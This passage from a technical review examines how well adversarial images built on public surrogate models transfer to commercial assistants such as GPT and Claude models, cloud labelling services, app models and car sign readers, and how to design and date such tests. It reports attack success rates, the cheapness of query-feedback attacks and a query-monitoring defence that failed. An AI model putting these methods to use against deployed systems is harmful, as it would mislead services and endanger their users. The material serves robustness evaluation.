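The attacks described so far used encoders such as CLIP, which plausibly resemble the assistants' hidden encoders. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) comes closer to the standard laboratory test. It generated untargeted adversarial images on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and tested 100 of them on three assistants. It scored each attack in two ways, by asking the assistant whether the picture showed its true class and by asking it to name the main object.

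| Attack | Question | Qwen2-VL (open) | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | Yes or no | 80% | 49% | 38% |
| BSR | Main object | 69% | 66% | 51% |
| Strongest new attack | Yes or no | 91% | 61% | 57% |
| Strongest new attack | Main object | 81% | 82% | 75% |

A plain ImageNet classifier can therefore be a useful surrogate even for a commercial assistant, at least for causing errors of any kind, though how useful depends on the question asked. The strongest attack did 30 points better on the open model than on Claude 3.5 with the yes-or-no question, but equally well on both with the open-ended question.

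A yes-or-no question gives the assistant the correct class and asks it to agree, which may help some models more than others. With the open question, correct but broader answers may count as errors, as can happen with labelling services. Asking both questions about the unaltered pictures would show how much of each rate comes from the attack.

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, images made with the BSR attack on a ResNet-50 succeeded 97% of the time against VGG-16 and 54% against ViT. The ViT rate better predicts BSR's results on GPT-4o, but this comparison covers only one attack and 100 images, and the GPT-4o result varies by 13 points depending on the question asked.

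### When the caption changes too

Some tests provide less direct evidence than their success rates suggest. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced SimVLA, an attack that changes each pixel value in a picture by at most 2/255 and replaces one word in its caption. The assistant is then asked whether the caption matches the picture, and the attack succeeds if it answers "mismatch".

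The researchers made the altered pairs using ALBEF, a public model that links pictures and text. They then tested the pairs on assistants and on other public models, where they checked whether a search with the picture still returned the right caption first. The table gives some of the success rates in percent.

| Attack | CLIP, caption search | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
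| SGA | 32.4 | 66.6 | 49.7 | 41.0 |
| DRA | 36.7 | 51.1 | 32.2 | 19.6 |
| SA-AET | 37.8 | 51.4 | 31.5 | 19.2 |
| SimVLA | 52.5 | 70.6 | 56.4 | 45.2 |

SimVLA comes first everywhere, but the ranking of the older attacks on the public search models doesn't carry over to the commercial assistants. SGA was weaker than SA-AET on all three search models that hadn't served as the surrogate, but it was stronger on all six commercial assistants and succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.5. SGA was also stronger on all three open assistants, so their results were a better guide than the search models' to which of the two attacks would do better on the commercial assistants.

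An attack on a caption search succeeds if any wrong caption scores even slightly higher than the right one, but an attack on an assistant works only if the assistant finds a clear mismatch, and it is instructed to overlook small differences. A public model that performs the same task as the target is therefore better for ranking attacks than one that only has a similar encoder.

The test can also count a correct answer as a successful attack. If an attack replaces "dog" with "truck" in the caption of a dog picture, the assistant is right to answer "mismatch" and has recognized the picture correctly. An attack that replaces a more important word will score higher even if its changes to the picture do nothing. In Ren and colleagues' search tests, changing one word usually transferred much better than changing the picture. From ALBEF to CLIP, a text-only attack succeeded 29.2% of the time and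 a picture-only attack 8.3%.

Testing the original picture with the altered caption, and the altered picture with the original caption, would separate the effects of the two alterations. Without these controls, SimVLA's result of 45 to 56% on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is weak evidence that small changes to pictures mislead these assistants.

### Websites and newer models

Most of these tests send pictures through a programming interface, while ordinary users upload them to a website or app, which may process them differently. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes examples from the assistants' own websites. In one, GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, so such attacks can work on the finished products. But selected examples don't establish a success rate, and the paper calls its method "response-guided", so the attack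 may have used earlier answers from the target.

The newest commercial models with success rates in these comparisons are the GPT-5.6 family, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The comparisons give no rates for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 models. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), another study of attacks on commercial assistants, warns against assuming that an untested model is equally vulnerable.

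The recent trend doesn't support a forecast either. From the first set of commercial models to the August set, IAU-FOA's success rate fell by about 10 points on OpenAI's models and 3 on Anthropic's, and rose by 3 on Google's. The evidence supports a guess about which of these attacks to try first on the newest assistants, but not about how often it will work.

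## Dating results and recording what was disclosed

The makers of commercial assistants usually give a new model a new name, so a study can at least state which model it attacked. But an image-labelling service can change while its name and web address stay the same. A success rate describes the service only on the days of the test and may be out of date before the paper appears.

### Unannounced updates

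Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019), in *Losing Confidence in Quality*, followed AWS Rekognition, Google Cloud Vision and Microsoft's Azure Computer Vision over 11 months in 2018 and 2019. They repeatedly sent each service the same photographs, about every eight days for the two larger collections. One service changed its top label for 16.19% of the 1,650 photographs in one collection and 5.85% of the 5,000 in the other. The companies did not tell developers about the changes.

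Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!*, give examples of top labels that changed between November 2018 and March 2019. One picture's label went from "tennis" to "sports", another's from "natural foods" to "granny smith", and a third's from "neighbourhood" to "blue". Customers could not request the older model.

Such changes can look like successful attacks. Suppose a tester sent the original tennis picture in November and an altered version in March. A rule that counts any change of top label would record a success even if the alteration had no effect. Two of the services in the 2019 study also changed the capitalisation of their labels, which a case-sensitive comparison could count as a new label on every picture. The tester therefore has to resend the original pictures whenever they send altered ones.

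### Steady accuracy, changed answers

*HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) reports on 1,761,417 responses collected from commercial services between 2020 and 2022. Performance changed over time in more than 60% of the 63 service-dataset pairs compared. Because 33 of those pairs involve speech or text, this figure is not a rate for vision services alone.

Some image services changed much more than others. Those that classify emotions in faces hardly changed. Google's image tagging became 1% less accurate on PASCAL, a public set of labelled photographs, and 3.7% more accurate on another set, MIR. The accuracy of Everypixel, a smaller company's tagging service, fell from 47% to 27% on a third set, COCO. An attack that counts as successful when the correct label is missing would probably have seemed much stronger on Everypixel in 2022 than in 2020, even if the attack had not improved.

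An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021), similarly found that accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of 36 pairs between spring 2020 and spring 2021. The yearly figures in *HAPI* show that ten of those 12 involved speech or text services. The other two involved services that read emotions from faces. Microsoft's accuracy rose 3.0 points on one dataset, and Google's fell 1.1 points on another.

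Accuracy alone can hide most of what an update does. Chen, Jin and colleagues therefore also measure prediction overlap, the share of inputs that get the same answer at two dates:

prediction overlap = inputs with the same answer at both dates ÷ all inputs

If the overlap is 90%, the update changed 10% of the answers, so accuracy changed by at most ten percentage points. It may have changed much less, because new mistakes offset corrected ones. Amazon's service for classifying film reviews as positive or negative changed about 10% of its answers, but its accuracy changed by only about one point. With two possible answers, every change either corrects a mistake or creates one, so a one-point drop means the update corrected about 4.5% of the answers and introduced mistakes in about 5.5%.

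Prediction overlap is a strict measure for image tagging because each answer is a set of labels, and adding one minor label changes the set even if every earlier label remains. Everypixel's overlap on COCO was below 30%, but many of the changed answers may not have affected whether an attack would count as successful.

There is no standard period after which a result expires. Chen, Jin and colleagues repeated some of their measurements in August 2022, about six months after the previous round. The image-tagging services had barely changed, but Google's service for reading text in pictures returned different output for more than 80% of the images in each of three datasets.

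### What an update can do to a success rate

If an attack succeeds on 55 of 100 pictures and an update then changes the outcome for ten of the 100, the new success rate depends on how many of those ten the attack had succeeded on before.

| Successes that became failures | Failures that became successes | New success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 45% |
| 5 | 5 | 55% |
| 0 | 10 | 65% |

If the update is equally likely to change the outcome for any picture, it will on average undo 5.5 successes and create 4.5, for a new rate of 54%. The rate could be as low as 45% or as high as 65%, but one near the middle is more likely unless the update made the service generally harder or easier to fool.

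An update could also reverse the ranking of two attacks. If the first attack started at 55% and the second at 40%, changing each attack's outcome on ten pictures, a tenth of the total, could lower the first to 45% and raise the second to 50%. A reversal that large would require the changes to consistently favour the second attack.

A tester can't derive the 10% from published figures for prediction overlap, because *HAPI* and the two studies by Cummaudo and colleagues used ordinary inputs and didn't measure attack success before and after an update. Results for adversarial images may change more often than results for ordinary ones, because many adversarial images only just fool the service. They could also change less often, because many changes to a list of labels don't affect the score.

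A service can also keep all its labels but lower their confidence scores, which pushes some correct labels below a fixed threshold and makes an attack look stronger. Chen, Jin and colleagues found the clearest example of a change in confidence in speech recognition. On one set of spoken digits, the average confidence of Microsoft's service rose by 31.7% between 2020 and 2021, while its accuracy fell by 1.5%. On COCO, the average confidence of the image-tagging services changed by less than 3%.

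### Checking for an update

Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues propose that developers keep a fixed set of pictures typical of their application. A program sends the set to the service on a schedule, compares the new responses with the saved ones, and raises an error if labels or scores have changed by more than a chosen amount. In their trial on 331 pictures whose responses had changed over time, the program flagged 2,461 substantial changes to sets of labels and 1,054 to confidence scores.

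The same check would work for an attack test. Google charged $15 for 10,000 image-tagging requests in both 2020 and 2022, so resending 1,000 pictures cost $1.50. With only 100 randomly chosen pictures, the true share of changed answers could be as high as about 3% even if none of them gets a new answer.

Overall accuracy is also a poor summary for targeted attacks. Chen, Cai and colleagues recommend comparing confusion matrices, which show how often a service gives each answer for each true class. IBM's speech service lost 7% accuracy on spoken digits partly because it began to mistake "four" for "five". A similar change in an image service could make one chosen label easier to obtain without affecting the others. The researchers' sampling method sends more queries for the classes and difficulty levels where the answers are least certain, and it needed up to 90% fewer queries than random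 sampling to reach the same precision.

Naming the model helps keep results comparable, as the closely matching GPT-5.4 results from two groups suggest. The date is still worth recording, because the company may change its image preprocessing or safety filters without changing the model's name.

### An update is not a repair

If an attack's success rate drops between two dates, the company may have fixed the weakness or replaced the model for unrelated reasons. The success rate alone doesn't show which happened. A new model that is more accurate overall should also make fewer mistakes on unaltered pictures and on pictures with random noise, while a repair aimed at one attack should mainly affect that attack's images.

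Suppose an attack's success rate falls from 55% to 20%. If the error rate under noise also falls, from 30% to 5%, the attack's margin over noise has shrunk from 25 points to 15, and most of the drop comes from the service becoming more robust to noise in general. If the error rate under noise stays at 30%, the service now handles the attack's images better than noisy ones, which suggests a defence against that kind of pattern. Even then, a new attack made on another surrogate might succeed as often as the old one once did.

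"Disclosure" in this field can refer to three separate events:

- A provider reveals which public model its own model came from.
- A researcher names the service that they attacked.
- A researcher reports the weakness to the vendor, which may then fix it.

They affect a published success rate in different ways, and the evidence for each is of very different quality.

### Knowing the model's origin

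Many companies build a classifier by taking a public model, keeping most of its layers and training the rest on their own pictures. This is called transfer learning, which is unrelated to the transfer of adversarial examples. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, call the public model the teacher and the finished one the student. Their attack uses the layers that the teacher and student share.

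Suppose the student kept the teacher's first K layers unchanged. The attacker takes a source picture x and a picture t from the class they want the student to report, and looks for an altered picture x′ that solves

minimise D(T(x′), T(t)) while d(x′, x) < P

Here T gives the output of the teacher's first K layers, D is the distance between two such outputs, d measures how much the picture has visibly changed, and P is the largest visible change allowed. The student's later layers receive only layer K's output. If x′ and t produced identical outputs there, the student would give both the same label, whatever its later layers had learned. In practice the match is imperfect because P limits how much the picture can change.

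The researchers tested four students, each trained in the way that gave the best accuracy for its task.

| Task | Teacher's layers kept unchanged | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | None | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Success depends heavily on how much of the public model the student keeps, although the tasks and budgets also differed. The 100% success rate for irises is weak evidence that the untargeted attack works, because that student was so sensitive to noise that randomly dropping 2% of the pixels cut its accuracy from 88% to 52%. The targeted rates are more convincing, since noise would rarely cause an image to be classified as one chosen person out of 1,000.

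Knowing the teacher helps only if the attack uses the shared layers. When Wang, Yao and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the teacher's final labels, fewer than 0.3% of the images fooled any of the students. That attack makes only small changes to images, so a stronger conventional attack might have transferred better.

If a company says only that it "fine-tuned" a public model, readers learn little about the model's safety. The targeted attack almost always failed on the flower student, whose layers had all been retrained. But when the researchers retrained every layer of another student by following a tutorial for PyTorch, a popular software library, the attack succeeded 87.4% of the time. The tutorial's training was brief and gentle, so it probably changed the teacher's weights very little. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) found the same pattern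 in newer public models. Attacks transferred poorly to fully retrained copies, but LoRA, a light fine-tuning method, gave no protection.

Keeping the teacher's name secret may not help much either. For each of seven public models, Wang, Yao and colleagues made a test picture that drives the output of the model's last shared layer to zero. Only a student built on that model then gives almost equal scores to every label. On a 0-to-1 scale of how unequal the scores were, matching pairs of picture and student came in below 0.06 and mismatched pairs above 0.44. This identified the teacher with a handful of queries, but only for students that had retrained just the last layer. An attack that begins this way is no longer zero-query transfer, because it has to query the target.

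### Success with and without that knowledge

Those results all depend on the attacker having the right teacher, so they don't show how much worse an attack would do after a wrong guess. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, made the comparison on models from real phone apps. They searched 62,822 Android apps and extracted 267 models. Of these, 182 were identical copies of Google's own, and at least half of the rest had a structure very similar to a model in Google's public collection.

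The researchers chose ten models that app developers had adapted from public ones and found ten pictures for each. They ran 11 attacks twice, once on the public model that the app had used and once on a public model picked at random. The average success rate was 23% with the public model the app had used and 7% with the random one.

This directly tests the value of knowing a model's origin, but with only 100 different pictures. The apps' developers had not announced where their models came from, so Huang and colleagues worked it out from the model files inside the apps. An attacker can't do that with a model that stays on a company's servers.

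Very little of the 7% may come from transfer, too. An app that identifies Pokémon got exactly two of the ten pictures wrong under each of the 11 attacks from a random model. An app for skin cancer got three wrong under ten of the attacks and four under the other. The study reports no error rate for unaltered pictures, but the simplest explanation is that the apps got these pictures wrong without any attack. If so, knowing the origin raised the attack's real contribution from almost nothing to about 16 percentage points, and the researchers understate the difference when they say it made attacks "more than 3 times better".

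Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.93 between an app model's similarity to its public original and the attack's success. The Pokémon and skin cancer models were the most similar, and their success rates include those suspicious failures. Subtracting each app's random-model rate lowers the correlation to about 0.76. The relationship probably exists, but ten models are too few to show how strong it is.

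*Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, makes a larger comparison, covering 352 classifiers fine-tuned from 21 families of public models with four methods and four datasets. It varied what the attacker knew and found that having the public model's weights was about as useful as knowing everything else about how the developer had built the target. The targets were research models, so the result doesn't show how a provider's preprocessing or filters would affect an attack.

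Good evidence therefore suggests that attackers do better when they know a model's origin, at least while the model retains much of the original. The origins of large ready-made services are mostly unknown, so we can only guess how large that advantage is against them. A transfer rate from a study in which the attacker knew the origin should not be used to predict success when the attacker doesn't know it.

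### Hiding the name of the target

Researchers sometimes conceal which service or product they tested. Wang, Xie and colleagues list five car models and say they tested four of them, but they don't say which four or which one failed to detect the altered STOP signs. They agreed with the companies to keep this anonymous when they reported the problem.

Because the vulnerable car is unnamed, nobody outside the team can buy one to repeat the test or check a later version of its software. The same researchers faced this problem with the FTE attack, whose developers had not named the car it fooled. The name can't affect how a car responds to a sign, and no study compares attack success on named and unnamed targets.

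Anonymity also makes it harder to judge how widely a result applies. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their tests represent at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023, but they counted the sales of all five brands, including one they did not test. Leaving out the untested brand lowers the share to between about 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was. Both estimates assume that every car a brand sells uses the same system as the car tested.

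Partial anonymity can be a reasonable compromise when naming a product would expose its users. Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues used it instead to avoid biasing readers. They name the three cloud services they followed but call them A, B and C in the results, so a tester who used one of these services in 2018 can't tell whether it was the one that changed its top labels.

### Reporting the weakness to the vendor

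A reported weakness may be fixed, which would make the published success rate obsolete. The best-documented case is in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by the security company McAfee. McAfee put stickers on a 35 mph sign and showed it to two 2016 Teslas with cameras from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye. The cameras read the sign as 85 mph.

The researchers had designed their stickers in the laboratory on a classifier, which misread a 35 as a 45, and the attack also worked on three public models. They then removed stickers from the sign in front of the car until only a strip of black tape about two inches long remained, lengthening the middle bar of the 3. The camera still read the sign as 85. An attacker could think of adding that tape without a surrogate model, so the test is stronger evidence that the sign reader was weak than that the attack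 transferred.

McAfee reported its findings to Tesla on 27 September 2019 and to Mobileye on 3 October, and published them in February 2020. Neither company announced a plan to fix the existing cameras. Mobileye said that newer versions dealt with the problem. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera did not appear to be vulnerable, though McAfee describes its testing of that vehicle as "very limited". The newest Teslas no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not appear to read speed signs at all.

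This comparison of two generations of hardware can't show that the report caused the improvement. The newer camera was probably well into development before McAfee contacted the company, and Mobileye may have changed it for other reasons. The older cameras stayed on the road unrepaired, so the correct forecast for a car depended on which camera it had, and a forecaster couldn't have known that from the test date alone.

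Vendors may also dispute that anything needs repair. TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding* reports Mobileye's response that a person could have misread the taped sign too. Ben-Gurion University's *Signs from above*, an account of another test, describes a call with Mobileye about a street sign that a projector had displayed to one of its cameras. Mobileye insisted that this was not a vulnerability, since the system had seen an image of a sign and accepted it.

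For other disclosures, there is no public record of a repair. Wang, Yao and colleagues shared their findings with Google, Microsoft and Facebook before publishing, but they had attacked only models they built themselves from those companies' tutorials, not deployed systems. Wang, Xie and colleagues notified the maker of the vulnerable car but don't name it, so outsiders can't test whether the maker fixed the problem.

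None of these studies ran the same attack, with controls, on the same system before and after a vendor's repair. Reporting an attack to the vendor plausibly lowers its later success rate, but so far this is only an inference. Success rates are lower on some newer assistants, but those models differ from the older ones in many ways, so reporting may not be the cause.

### How selective reporting can bias the record

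Researchers publish success rates from only some of the tests they run, and leaving out the services on which a new attack did badly can noticeably raise its average. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of pictures on six services. Its average is 35%, but leaving out the two most resistant services raises it to 45%.

Reporting to vendors also affects which results become public. A failed attack gives researchers nothing to report and often little to publish, so the cases with a documented vendor response are mostly successes. But a company that finds and fixes a weakness itself may never mention it, and an agreement with a vendor may prevent researchers from publishing a successful attack or naming the product. The missing failures make deployed systems look easier to fool than they are, the other omissions make them look harder, and nobody has measured the net effect.

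Publishing only the best of several test results can make it look as if a vendor has fixed a service that has not changed. Suppose an attack's true success rate stays at 50%, and researchers run five separate tests of 100 pictures each and publish the best result. The published rate will average about 56% by chance alone. When another team repeats the test a year later, it will get about 50%, and a reader may credit the vendor with a six-point improvement.

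Wang, Xie and colleagues avoided much of this by publishing their many failures alongside their two successes. Reporting only the successes would have badly misled readers about commercial cars in general.

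## Designing and reporting a test that can predict

Selective reporting is harder when the tester writes down a prediction before querying the service. Published service tests usually include only the outcome, and Wang and colleagues, who reviewed and benchmarked transfer attacks, found no standard framework for evaluating them even on public models. The procedure below is for a tester who has the provider's permission and an agreed number of queries. It checks whether success rates on public models predict success on that service.

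### Choosing the claim

The tester first decides whether the public models are supposed to predict how often an attack will succeed (level), which attacks will succeed most often (ranking) or an upper limit on any attack's success rate (worst case). A worst-case claim might be that no zero-query attack with a budget of 16/255 will succeed more than 20% of the time. If the tester chooses after seeing the results, a forecast with badly wrong levels can still be presented as a good ranking.

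Worst-case claims are the hardest to support, because an attack the tester didn't try may succeed where the others failed. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks come with no guarantee of success, and their failure doesn't guarantee that a defender is safe either. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary models 6% of the time on average, while those made on an adversarially trained Swin-B with the same budget fooled them 78% of the time. A tester who had tried only the ResNet-50 would have greatly underestimated the worst case. If the highest success rate keeps rising as the tester adds surrogates, the tester hasn't yet found the worst case.

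### Fixing the conditions and the scoring rule

Next, the tester fixes the perturbation budget, the attack's goal and the rule for counting a success, because a forecast made under one set of conditions may not hold under another. In the same study, untargeted images made with OPS on a ResNet-50 had an average transfer rate of 71.9% at a budget of 16/255 and 14.3% at 4/255. The rate for targeted images at 16/255 was 11.7%.

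The tester should set the label mapping and confidence threshold using clean pictures that are not part of the test. Adjusting them after reading the responses to the altered pictures can unintentionally push the result towards the forecast. Rescoring the saved responses under a second reasonable scoring rule will show how much the result depends on this choice. If the forecast is right under only one of the two rules, the tester should report that.

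### Holding out public models

The public models used for the forecast must not have been used to make the images or tune the attack, and they should differ from the surrogate in architecture and training. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that supposedly black-box attacks often rely on facts about the target that a real attacker might not know, such as its training data or number of classes. Testing on another ImageNet classifier gives the attack both advantages.

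Researchers can split the public models into three groups, using one to make the attack images, one to choose the attack's settings and one to forecast success against the deployed system. If success rates are much higher in the second group than in the third, the attack is probably tuned too closely to particular models. If success rates vary widely within the third group, the forecast needs a wide range.

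### How many images

The test also has to be large enough to settle the claim. Suppose one attack fools the service 65% of the time and another 55%. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference, and 80% is a common minimum. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of images when both attacks use the same originals:

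n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

v = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. The correlation ρ measures how far the two attacks tend to succeed on the same pictures. If the results are independent, ρ is zero and v is 0.2275 + 0.2475 = 0.475, so

n = 7.85 × 0.475 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 373

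If each attack is tested on a separate set of pictures, the tester needs 373 pictures per attack. With 100 per attack, the test has only about a 31% chance of detecting this ten-point difference.

Using the same originals for both attacks usually reduces the number, because some pictures are easier to attack than others.

| Correlation between the attacks' results | Pictures that only one attack turns into a success | Originals needed |
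|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.5% | 373 |
| 0.25 | 36.6% | 280 |
| 0.5 | 24.8% | 187 |
| 0.75 | 12.9% | 94 |

A picture on which both attacks succeed, or both fail, gives no information about which is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes this point about comparisons of video models, and it holds for any paired test. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard for comparing classifiers on paired data, therefore compares the number of pictures on which only the first attack succeeded with the number on which only the second did. A ten-point difference is easier to distinguish from chance when these disagreements are rare.

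Kotawala found that pairing reduced the required number by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons of language models. No equivalent figure exists for attacks on image services, so the tester has to estimate the correlation. The held-out public models provide a rough estimate without querying the service, but a cautious tester would allow for a lower correlation on the service itself.

Two mistakes can make a test too small. The first, which Kotawala warns against, is to take a sample-size formula based on the variance of a single group and multiply the result by 1 − ρ. When the correlation ρ is 0.5, this gives about 94 originals instead of the 187 needed. The second is to ignore the number of comparisons. Three attacks make three pairs to compare, and dividing the 5% false-alarm allowance among them raises the number of originals needed from 187 to about 249.

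### Recording the forecast

Before the first query, the tester saves the final image files and writes down a predicted success rate for each attack, a range around each rate, and a predicted ranking of the attacks. Giving a dated copy to someone else makes later changes easy to detect. Without a range, a forecast of "about 50%" can seem right whether the result is 40% or 60%.

The tester should also record a simple baseline forecast, such as one success rate for every attack, taken from an earlier test of the service. Public models are worth using to predict absolute success rates only if they beat this baseline, and Inception-v3 did not beat it in Zhao and colleagues' data on Google.

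### Running the test

The tester then sends the clean, noise and attack versions of every picture in random order over the same period, to reduce the chance of mistaking an update to the service for an effect of the attack. Resending some clean pictures at the end will usually reveal an update.

Pictures that the service gets wrong even when unaltered need separate treatment. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* counts only pictures that every system in the comparison got right before alteration. A tester can find out which pictures a service gets right only by sending it the clean versions. To keep the test zero-query, it is safest to make all the altered images before sending any clean ones, and then exclude the pictures the service got wrong. The remaining pictures may be easier than the service's usual ones, so the report should give success rates both before and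 after the exclusions.

### Comparing the forecast with the outcome

Suppose a tester sends 240 unaltered pictures to the service and drops the 40 it gets wrong. The table shows two forecasts for three attacks on the remaining 200. All the numbers are invented.

| Attack | Forecast from the average held-out model | Forecast from the hardest held-out model | Result on the service |
|---|---|---|---|
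| A | 80% | 44% | 52% |
| B | 66% | 50% | 45% |
| C | 49% | 33% | 30% |
| Average error in level | 22.7 points | 5.3 points | |
| Pairs of attacks in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | |

The error in level is the average distance between forecast and result, so for the first forecast it is (28 + 21 + 19) ÷ 3 = 22.7 points. That forecast ranks the attacks correctly but would seriously mislead a company about its exposure. The second is much closer on level but would lead a tester with few queries to choose B instead of A. A flat guess of 42% for every attack would have been off by 8.3 points on average, which is better than the first forecast but worse than the second.

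Ranking three attacks correctly is weak evidence, since random guessing does it one time in six. The order of A and B is also uncertain. A succeeded on 14 more pictures than B, but how strongly this favors A depends on how often their results differed. If only A succeeded on 27 pictures and only B on 13, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If the counts were 47 and 33, the chance would be about 15%.

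Multiplying the first forecast by 0.65 reduces the average error to 1.3 points, but the tester chose 0.65 after seeing the results. The correction therefore only describes those three attacks and hasn't been tested on a new one. Suppose a fourth attack succeeds 60% of the time on the held-out models. The correction predicts 39% on the service. If the result is 24% on 200 pictures, the error is much too large to attribute to sampling.

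### Repeating it

A second, later round should use both the saved images and new ones. Services change without notice, so the tester needs the saved images to check whether the old result still holds. New images and at least one new attack show whether the forecasting method works beyond the cases used to develop it. If the saved images give the same result but the forecast fails on the new ones, the service probably hasn't changed much and the first forecast was lucky or too narrow. If results on the saved images have changed, the tester should check their clean and noise versions before concluding that the forecast was wrong.

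### Attacks that use the service's answers

A transfer rate on public models forecasts how often an attacker's first attempt will succeed. Many attackers can make more than one attempt, and some attacks use each response from the system to choose the next image. Results for first attempts and for attacks that use feedback need separate columns, because feedback can make success nearly certain even when the transfer rate is mediocre.

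*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) introduced BASES, which makes images on up to 20 public models and adjusts each model's weight using the target's answers. *Transferability of White-box Perturbations* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Dispersed Sampling Attack (DSA), which tries varied images from several public models and favours the models whose images have worked. Both papers report results on public targets with and without feedback, for targeted attacks with BASES and untargeted attacks with DSA.

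| Attack | Public target | One attempt | With feedback | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | VGG-19 | 54% | 96% | 3.0 |
| BASES | DenseNet-121 | 75.5% | 99.4% | 1.8 |
| DSA using FGSM | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 53.4% | 98.7% | 166.4 |
| DSA using FIA | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 67.3% | 99.3% | 63.5 |
| DSA using MI-FGSM | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 76.6% | 99.1% | 91.0 |

The three attacks that DSA builds on are 23 points apart on a single attempt and less than one point apart with feedback. A defender who ranked them by transfer rate would learn almost nothing about which is most dangerous to a service that doesn't restrict queries.

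The high first-attempt rates for BASES also depend on targets that resemble its surrogates. The 20 surrogates included two VGG networks and two DenseNets. When Cai and colleagues tried saved images on a large vision transformer, which resembled few of the surrogates, the first image succeeded only 18% of the time. Trying more of the saved images raised the success rate to 63%.

BASES changed the top label of 91 of 100 pictures on Google Cloud Vision, with an average of 2.9 queries per picture and a perturbation budget of 12/255. Cai and colleagues don't report a first-attempt rate or a noise rate for this test, so the 91% can't be used to measure zero-query transfer.

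Shen and colleagues tested DSA on four services with a limit of 1,000 queries per picture. They judged success by the broad category each service returned, which is harder to change than a specific label.

| Service | Success, L2 limit | Average queries | Success, L-infinity limit | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 90% | 171 | 70% | 335 |
| Azure | 90% | 133 | 90% | 133 |
| Baidu | 90% | 139 | 85% | 168 |
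| Tencent | 100% | 30 | 90% | 108 |

Each figure comes from only 20 pairs of pictures. A rate of 90% means 18 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. The test is good evidence that all four services were vulnerable, but it is too small to show reliably which was most vulnerable.

The query averages overstate how many queries the successful attacks took, because each failure counts as the full 1,000. On AWS under the L2 limit, two failures account for 2,000 of roughly 3,430 queries, so the 18 successes averaged about 79. The same calculation gives averages between 9 and 49 for the other seven entries.

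A low transfer rate therefore offers a defender little protection when outsiders can query the system cheaply. Shen and colleagues put typical prices at $0.30 to $1.50 per thousand requests and typical limits at 120 to 1,800 requests per minute. At those rates, 200 queries would cost at most 30 cents and take less than two minutes. Even without feedback, 20 independent attempts with a 10% chance each would have an 88% chance of at least one success, although attempts on the same picture are unlikely to be fully independent.

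Monitoring for suspicious queries may not be enough either. In tests on CIFAR-10, Blacklight, a defence that looks for queries resembling earlier ones, did not reduce DSA's 100% success rate. Adversarial training reduced it to 9% under the L-infinity limit, but the rate rose to 56% when the attacker also had an adversarially trained surrogate.

A few queries can matter even if the attacker never refines an image. In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) used a handful of preliminary queries to choose the best surrogate for a target. They found that a transfer attack using a randomly chosen surrogate had an almost 50% chance of doing worse than an attack using queries alone. A study that chose its surrogate with queries should report them, even if each final image had only one attempt.

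### Whether an attacker can pick the image that will work

Some attackers can't risk a failed attempt. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) give the example of someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition. An 80% chance of success leaves a 20% chance of detection, which they consider unacceptable to that attacker. Such an attacker needs to know whether one particular image will transfer, and can't learn that from a success rate over a thousand images.

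To test this, the researchers trained 102 copies of a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights, and used two as surrogates and 100 as targets. They made a matching set of 10,000 untargeted adversarial images on each surrogate, with identical settings. For 80% of the results, the choice of surrogate made no difference to whether an image fooled a target. But many images fooled no target, and without them the agreement fell to 27%. A laboratory copy with the same design and training data was therefore a poor guide to which individual images would fool a target.

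In another experiment, with handwritten digits, Katzir and Elovici compared how well the same images transferred to 100 neural networks and to 100 random forests, a very different type of classifier. The correlation was only 0.24. They conclude that predicting a single image's success is practically impossible without inside knowledge of the target, and that attackers who fear failure pose little threat through transfer.

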